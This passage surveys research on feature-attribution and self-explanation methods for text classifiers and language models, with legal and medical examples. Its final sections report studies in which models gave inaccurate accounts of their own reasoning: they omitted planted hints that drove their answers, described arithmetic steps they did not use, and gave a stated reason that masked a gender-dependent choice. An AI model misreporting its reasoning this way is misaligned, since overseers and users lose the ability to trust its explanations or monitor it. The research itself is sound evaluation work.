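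Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) ranked the explanation methods differently in *GECOBench*. They wrote 1,610 sentences in a female, a male and a non-binary version, changing only words such as "she", "his" and "aunt", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. They then measured the share of total attribution that fell on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT.

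No method beat a simple calculation of how strongly each word correlates with the label in the data, which does not use the model. The methods may still be faithful to the model. Only the changed words predict the label, but BERT learned from other text before this training and may still associate "kitchen" with women. If so, a heat map that highlights "kitchen" would accurately show the model's bias. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot tell such bias from other artefacts, and explanations did improve when they retrained the layer that turns words into numbers.

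*GECOBench* therefore tests the model and the method together, whereas Bastings and colleagues first established what the model relied on. This difference and the different scoring rules may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about integrated gradients.

### Scrambling the network

A method can also fail by producing much the same heat map whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the heat map changes. The second trains a network to memorize shuffled labels and compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the original labels.

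In tests on images, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the network's weights became random. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, hardly changed. Its heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. For integrated gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were random, but the correlation with the original signed scores fell to around zero. Both methods multiply by the input, which carries the shape of the picture into the heat map.

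This result does not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test on BERT with sentences from movie reviews. After they randomized the weights, the integrated gradients scores bore almost no resemblance to the originals. They suggest that summing the products for each token lets positive and negative values cancel, which removes the input's influence. Edin and colleagues use the L2 norm, which prevents this cancelling, so their version would need its own test.

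Passing a sanity check is only a minimum requirement, since random scores change every time and would pass too. Failing one is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

A legal researcher could still learn something from this check with little effort. Summing L2-norm scores favours long paragraphs, so if a scrambled classifier matched a lawyer's choices as well as the trained one did, the agreement would come from paragraph length rather than from anything the classifier had learned.

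### The same score for opposite models

Even a correctly computed score may lack the information a user wants. For example, suppose the output of three invented classifiers depends only on how many months the applicant spent in custody, which is zero in the baseline and eleven in the actual case.

| Classifier | Output at 0 months | At 10 months | At 11 months | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
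| Levels off after three months | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rises steadily | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Peaks at six months, then falls | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP both give the detention a score of 0.50 in all three classifiers, because the score must equal the output at eleven months minus the output at zero. Yet if the detention had been one month shorter, the output would stay the same in the first classifier, fall in the second and rise in the third.

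*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

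The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any given way near the present value and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of ordinary size can. For any behaviour near the present value and any score, there is then a model with both. If a user tries to infer the behaviour from the attribution scores alone,

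specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature. For a rule that decides this, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly identifying one that does not. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than guessing.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and explanations might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include text.

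The theorem applies less directly to words, because a word is either present or absent and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. Even so, the score of 0.5 that integrated gradients and Shapley values give "hypertension" does not show what deleting the word would do. The theorem does not cover occlusion, LIME or integrated gradients with an L2 norm (which does not satisfy completeness), but these methods may still be unreliable.

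Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. Suppose a feature can change the output by at most L times its own change. Checking n random values within a distance δ then detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, the number rises to roughly 20,000.

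### What later theory adds

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when a user can learn anything about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one. For tabular data, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple, for example that its output changes slowly or its decision trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying this information with the explanation. For a large network, however, a developer may be unable to give a useful limit on the model's complexity.

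Others have dropped the properties the theorem depends on. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. Adding the same number to all its scores changes nothing, so only comparisons between scores have meaning. Such methods still need testing, because avoiding the theorem's conditions does not guarantee better answers.

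Correlated features can cause disagreement even when every score is right. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that if retraining can reverse which of two correlated features a model relies on more, no ranking can order every feature, be faithful to each model and stay the same after retraining. The proof concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, but explanations of a single prediction can differ for the same reason. If most complaints from one regional court also mention the same prison, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on the court, and another may produce one that relies on the prison. Their heat maps would differ, though each could be faithful to its own classifier.

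### Legal rules written down in advance

In real cases, lawyers dispute what ought to decide the outcome. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a small area of law and generating cases from its rules. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) describes such experiments on welfare benefits and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. The cases are lists of facts, such as age and gender, rather than texts. One condition in the welfare rules is that a man must be over 65 and a woman over 60.

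Besides ordinary test cases, the researchers built test sets that each target a single condition. If almost every ineligible applicant in the training data fails some condition other than age, a network can predict well without learning the exact age rule, and the age test set will show this. Changing the composition of the training data raised accuracy on the tests for age and one other condition by roughly 30%.

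In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to networks of this kind. The methods showed which features affected the decisions and how this changed with the training data. But a network could be accurate and use the relevant features while following an unsound rule. Suppose a network grants the benefit to men over 65 and women over 55. Age and gender would both get high scores, and an expert would agree that both are relevant, but the network would be wrong about every woman between 56 and 60.

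An explanation can therefore agree closely with an expert even when the model is faulty. In the custody case, a heat map could highlight the eleven months even if the classifier treated a longer detention as a reason to find no violation. A method with signed scores might reveal this error, but it would not reveal a wrong threshold. Test cases that vary only the length of detention would reveal a wrong threshold.

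### When the reference answer is incomplete

The expert may also have marked the text with a different question in mind from the one the model had to answer. T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared their models for predicting violated articles with paragraphs that an expert had marked as clearly indicating which articles the applicant invoked. They assumed that the same paragraphs matter for deciding whether those articles were violated. But a paragraph describing the government's successful defence could decide the outcome without indicating a complaint, and a model that correctly relied on it would score lower.

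For the other task, the expert marked paragraphs that suggested a violation, including in five of the 25 test cases that were actually inadmissible. A model that correctly predicted no violation in those cases might rely on quite different passages. The expert also knew many of the decisions beforehand, which may have influenced her choices.

To settle whether a highlighted passage is acceptable, experts need to judge the passage directly, preferably without knowing whether a person or a program selected it. A second set of marks would not settle this.

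### How far do planted answers carry over?

A planted token is much easier to find than most legal evidence because it determines the label every time. The word "represented", by contrast, also appears in 17% of violations, so a classifier has to combine it with other clues. Bastings and colleagues found that most methods did worse on longer texts, and even their longer movie reviews were far shorter than a typical Strasbourg case. They did not test legal text or classifiers that divide a document into blocks, and they caution that other shortcuts might give different results.

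A method's failure to find a planted shortcut is therefore more informative than its success. If it misses a token that determines every label, there is little reason to trust its heat maps for that type of model. A method that finds the token may still fail to explain a conclusion that rests on four extensions described in different paragraphs.

Developers can make the test more realistic by planting the shortcut in their own data. For Strasbourg cases, they could add an invented registry reference to some training documents, let it determine the label, and train a copy of the classifier. A harder version could require two references in distant paragraphs. This would show whether the method works on documents of the right length and on the right kind of network, although the copy is not the classifier in use.

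### Finding the fault in a particular case

Editing the text directly is the best first step because it tests the classifier in use. In the custody case, a researcher could replace the regional court's name with another court's, as in the Swiss experiment, and separately shorten the detention and give each extension its own reasons. These edits keep the document complete, which avoids most of the problems with masked text. Other lawyers could then judge whether the highlighted passage is relevant.

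| Changing the highlighted text alters the prediction | Changing the expert's text alters the prediction | Other experts accept the highlighted text | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Model |
| No | Yes | Either | Method |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partly the model, and the method missed some evidence |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Expert's marks are incomplete |
| No | No | Either | Unclear, so change passages in groups |

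The last row often means that the document contains the same evidence twice, so the researcher has to change both passages together. If the method seems to be at fault, the researcher can test it on a planted shortcut and a scrambled network to see whether it fails generally or only on this document. If the model seems to be at fault, simple decision trees can suggest which other words to test.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues came close to this combination. They edited the text, used simple models to find suspicious words and consulted an expert. They did not test whether integrated gradients could find a planted shortcut in such long cases, or ask a second lawyer to judge the highlighted paragraphs. Their experiments show that the original model was faulty, but not how much of the disagreement remaining after the correction came from the method or the expert.

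## Do the methods still work on large language models?

The classifiers discussed so far output a number for each category, and an attribution score explains that number. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, outputs text. Given the custody case, it might write three paragraphs concluding that the state breached the right to liberty. Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can still explain such an answer in principle, but they need things a language model often doesn't provide.

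### What changes when the output is text

One problem is that a large language model's written answer doesn't come with a single number to explain, as a classifier's label does. If only a few answers are possible, researchers can prompt the model to answer with a single letter and use that letter's probability. For longer answers, they can remove part of the prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to its original answer. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can only compare the new answer with the original and judge how far the meaning has changed. Some of the difference may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

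Computing time is another obstacle, since the model must answer every masked copy of the prompt. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports that a fairly small language model that reasoned in writing before answering typically took 18 to 29 seconds per question. At that speed, 512 masked copies run one after another would take roughly two and a half to four hours. Gradients would be faster to compute, but they require access to the network's weights, which companies keep secret for closed models.

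Language models can also generate explanations of their own outputs. These take almost no effort to produce and read well, but they come from the same system whose output needs explaining.

### Models that return only a decision

Delaunay mainly studied a new type of compact model that avoids some of these problems. Developers train an existing language model to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. This restores the single score. A Shapley-based explanation with 512 masked copies takes 13 to 54 seconds on the faster models.

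Delaunay tested explanations on 100 inputs. Sixty were pairs of sentences in which people had highlighted the important words. The other 40 were invented emergency notes, which the model had to classify as immediate, urgent or non-urgent. Each note mixed neutral filler with planted clinical indicators, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the notes in the full set also contained an alarming detail with no diagnostic value.

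Shapley-based scores clearly beat occlusion, which here means deleting one word at a time, on all three measures of faithfulness. LIME did about as well as the Shapley-based scores. The methods ranked differently on plausibility. The table shows where each method's top words fell in the emergency notes, for correct predictions by one of the smallest models.

| Method | On clinical indicators | On the alarming detail, where present |
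|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 55% | 16% |
| LIME | 50% | 13% |
| Kernel SHAP | 48% | 14% |
| Random scores | 33% | 26% |

Occlusion's explanations therefore looked slightly more sensible to a clinician but were less faithful to the model. The difference in plausibility may be due to chance, because this model classified only 62% of the full set of notes correctly, which would leave about 25 of the 40 notes for the comparison. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With Shapley-based scores, the share of top-ranked words that fell on indicators rose from 40% for the smallest model to 58% for one with 9 billion parameters.

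One note about a stroke shows why occlusion can fail. It mentions "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the model gave immediate care a probability of 0.987. Deleting any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01, because the other symptoms were enough to keep it high. Occlusion's top five words included "glasses", from a sentence about reading glasses. Kernel SHAP ranked "slurred" first, although it put "ambulance" second.

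The faithfulness tests delete words in groups, which favours methods that also mask words in groups. Delaunay also ran an experiment with planted rules, because ordinary test data rarely show which words decide the answer. One rule, for example, was to classify a note as immediate if it contains either of two code words. When a model followed an either-or rule like this, 97% to 99% of the top words by Shapley-based scores were code words, compared with 74% for LIME and 64% for occlusion. When the rule required both words, every method scored 96% or 97%. The lower scores on either-or rules reflect the same problem as "hypertension" and "HTN", here in models built from language models.

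The emergency notes are artificial, and Delaunay warns that real ones are more ambiguous. The results are for models that return a decision without reasons, so they don't show how to explain a written answer.

### Tracing an answer to sentences in the prompt

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) present a method for explaining written answers from closed models. It scores whole sentences in the prompt by their influence on a chosen sentence in the answer.

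It uses two small networks. The first learns from the language model's past prompts and answers to judge whether an answer fits a prompt. It outputs a number called the energy, which is low for a good fit. During training it has to tell real pairs from false ones, for example part of a prompt matched with part of another prompt's answer. The second network then learns to select prompt sentences by minimizing

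energy(selected sentences, answer sentence) − energy(other sentences, answer sentence) + penalty for length

The selected sentences should fit the answer well, and the rest should fit it badly. MaRC applies nearly the same idea to court cases but runs the classifier itself. The new method uses the small network in place of the language model, so an explanation needs no further calls to the language model. LIME needed 1,000 calls for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences. The new method needed 20,000 calls for training, so after 20 prompts it uses fewer calls in total than LIME.

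To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues asked two language models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then gave each model only the selected facts, or only the others, and used a separate program to judge whether the new biography still implied the original sentence. The table shows the result with the selected facts minus the result with the others, so higher is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
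|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Matching the wording of facts and answer | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Scores from the language model itself | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| New method | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The new method came close to LIME with a fraction of the computation. Rezaee and colleagues report that it beat the models' own explanations, but on this measure it did so only for Llama. Gemma's explanations of its own answers scored better than every other method. The methods could also select different numbers of facts, which affects both parts of the test. Rezaee and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the original sentence and the closest sentence in the new biography. LIME and simple text matching did far better than the new method on this measure, and the researchers attribute the difference to shared wording.

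Deletion tests can understate how much a language model used a passage in its prompt, because the model may have learned the same information in training. For example, a model may write the same sentence about where a famous person was born even without that fact in the prompt.

Like Rule of Thumb, Rezaee and colleagues' new method may give a high score to a sentence that predicts an answer without influencing it. They acknowledge that it describes observed patterns and doesn't establish causes. They tested it on general questions and biographies, so its value for a 4,300-token judgment is unknown.

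### Scoring combinations of phrases

A single score per word can't show whether two words are interchangeable or both necessary. An interaction score can. For two words a and b, it takes four runs of the model:

interaction = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

For the model that needs either "hypertension" or "HTN", this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the model that needs both "diabetes" and "neuropathy", it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. On planted rules, Delaunay found that the sign was correct at least 98% of the time. Knowing the signs can also help predict a model's decisions. One language model correctly predicted 80% of a smaller model's decisions on 55 test notes, with or without Shapley-based word scores. When it also received the signs of the interactions, it predicted 98%. Delaunay tried three other models as predictors, and only one improved much.

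Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, applied interactions to language models that judge criminal and human rights cases. Legal experts chose ten phrases in each case. The researchers ran the model on masked versions of the text, of which ten phrases allow 1,024, and described its scores by a formula:

score = baseline + effects of AND groups + effects of OR groups

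An AND group has an effect only when all its phrases are present, and an OR group when at least one is. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually describe someone else's conduct. An AND effect counted as reliable if its group contained a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The reliable part of an OR effect was the share of relevant phrases in its group.

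In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing slight injuries. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. SaulLM, a language model trained on legal text, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. "Slightly injured" and "bit" raised its score for that answer by 0.47 and 0.33. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did. Only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects was reliable, compared with 44.5% for a Chinese legal model.

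Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or wrong across the four models tested. This doesn't mean that over half of each judgment rested on the wrong facts, because the percentage counts effects at full size even when they cancel out. The effects of the shovel and the death nearly cancel, for example, and the researchers found that more than 60% of all effects cancelled in this way. Replacing Bob's actions with something harmless would test more directly whether they affect the judgment of Andy.

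The formula's exact fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ten phrases allow about 2,000 possible effects, more than the number of masked texts, so for any model, some version of the formula will fit perfectly. The researchers choose a version with few large effects, which makes the explanation simpler but does not prove that the model calculates in those steps.

Changing the victim in a robbery case from a judge to a volunteer gave clearer evidence of a fault. SaulLM answered "Robbery" for the judge and "Not mentioned" for the volunteer. More than 80% of the effects counted as reliable in both versions, so a high percentage of reliable effects did not rule out a serious bias.

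### Swapping the law that the model cites

When a language model writes that a prison breached Article 8 because staff read a detainee's medical letters, it gives a fact and a legal rule as reasons for its answer. A high score on a heat map similarly marks a passage as a reason. Researchers can test both kinds of explanation by changing the supposed reason, leaving everything else alone and recording whether the answer changes.

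In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with seven language models that anyone can download. They told the models to reason in writing, name the law they relied on and give a verdict. Then they replaced the legal authority in the prompt and asked again, usually with 30 cases per model. The table shows the range across models for the main comparison on each kind of text.

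| Text | Replacement | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg cases | Article 8 (private life) by Article 3 (torture) | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure by economic activity | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual duty by another | 43% to 50% |
| Extracts from US judgments | Name of the cited precedent by "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but they were much less consistent in changing their verdicts when the authority changed. Some verdicts also changed for reasons unrelated to the law. Rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts. A made-up authority altered 10% to 52% of verdicts on Strasbourg cases, and for two of the five models tested, it altered more verdicts than the real replacement did.

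The same facts may breach both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict can be correct. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the correct answers differ. On Strasbourg cases, the models changed their verdict 21% to 53% of the time, whereas a perfect model always would. Ordinary mistakes explain part of the shortfall. A model that is right 80% of the time on each question, with independent errors, would change its verdict in only 68% of such cases.

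Another weakness of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the reason. Only the test with precedents avoids this, because the question and the possible answers stay the same. But the extract may already describe the rule that the precedent stands for, which would make the name redundant. The low figures in that test show that the models didn't need the name, but not whether they used it.

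### Deleting the reasons a model gives

Researchers have run similar tests on medical exam questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models to answer 150 questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate, about 10%, when they blanked out reasoning steps for three closed models, including ChatGPT-5.

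These figures probably make the written reasons look worse than they are, because deleting one of four signs of the same disease can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used that sign. Redundancy would also help explain why deletions changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. An uncertain model may also change its answer just because someone asks again, and their score counts that as a sign of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a related criticism and argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as conclusive.

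A finer measure would record changes in the model's confidence as well as changes in its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes one that compares how much each concept affects the answer probabilities with how often the model's explanations cite that concept.

The clearest evidence against models' written explanations comes from planted hints. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints. The hint therefore caused most of these wrong answers, which provides a known cause to check the explanations against, as planted tokens do. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

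### Written reasons or attribution scores?

Attribution scores have a strong advantage in a case like this. If deleting the hint restores the original answer, occlusion gives the hint a high score, whether or not the model mentions it. A model may also be unable to describe its own calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up approximate sums. When asked how it had added them, the model described carrying the one.

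Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. In 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance, a central claim depended on those steps accurately describing the model's reasoning. The researchers recommend further checks before anyone treats the steps as an accurate description, but still consider them useful for communicating with users and monitoring models.

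The best case for written reasons is that they help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Other language models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is

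gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that the explanations removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.3. The 18 models had gains of 0.11 to 0.37. Their own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about its own reasoning that an outside observer lacks.

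Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Few studies compare written reasons with attribution scores. In Rezaee and colleagues' biography test, LIME was more faithful than Llama's own scores but slightly less faithful than Gemma's. The models' own scores were for sentences, however, and such scores leave out most of what a written reason can express. In Delaunay's study of emergency notes, 57% of the top words from Shapley-based scores for one language model fell on clinical indicators, compared with 45% of the words the same model listed as its reasons. That comparison measures plausibility,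 and the model answered in a different format each time.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes one set of attribution scores for the model's decision and another for the text of its explanation, then checks whether the same parts of the prompt score highly in both. A mismatch suggests that the explanation draws on different evidence from the decision, but only if the attribution scores are faithful.

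Written reasons can express what a heat map can't, such as a threshold or an exception. In the custody case, a model could write that the four extensions breached the right to liberty because the court repeated its reasons each time, while a heat map could only colour the sentences about the extensions. A lawyer could test whether the repetition mattered to the model by giving each extension its own reasons, running the case several times and seeing whether the answer changes.
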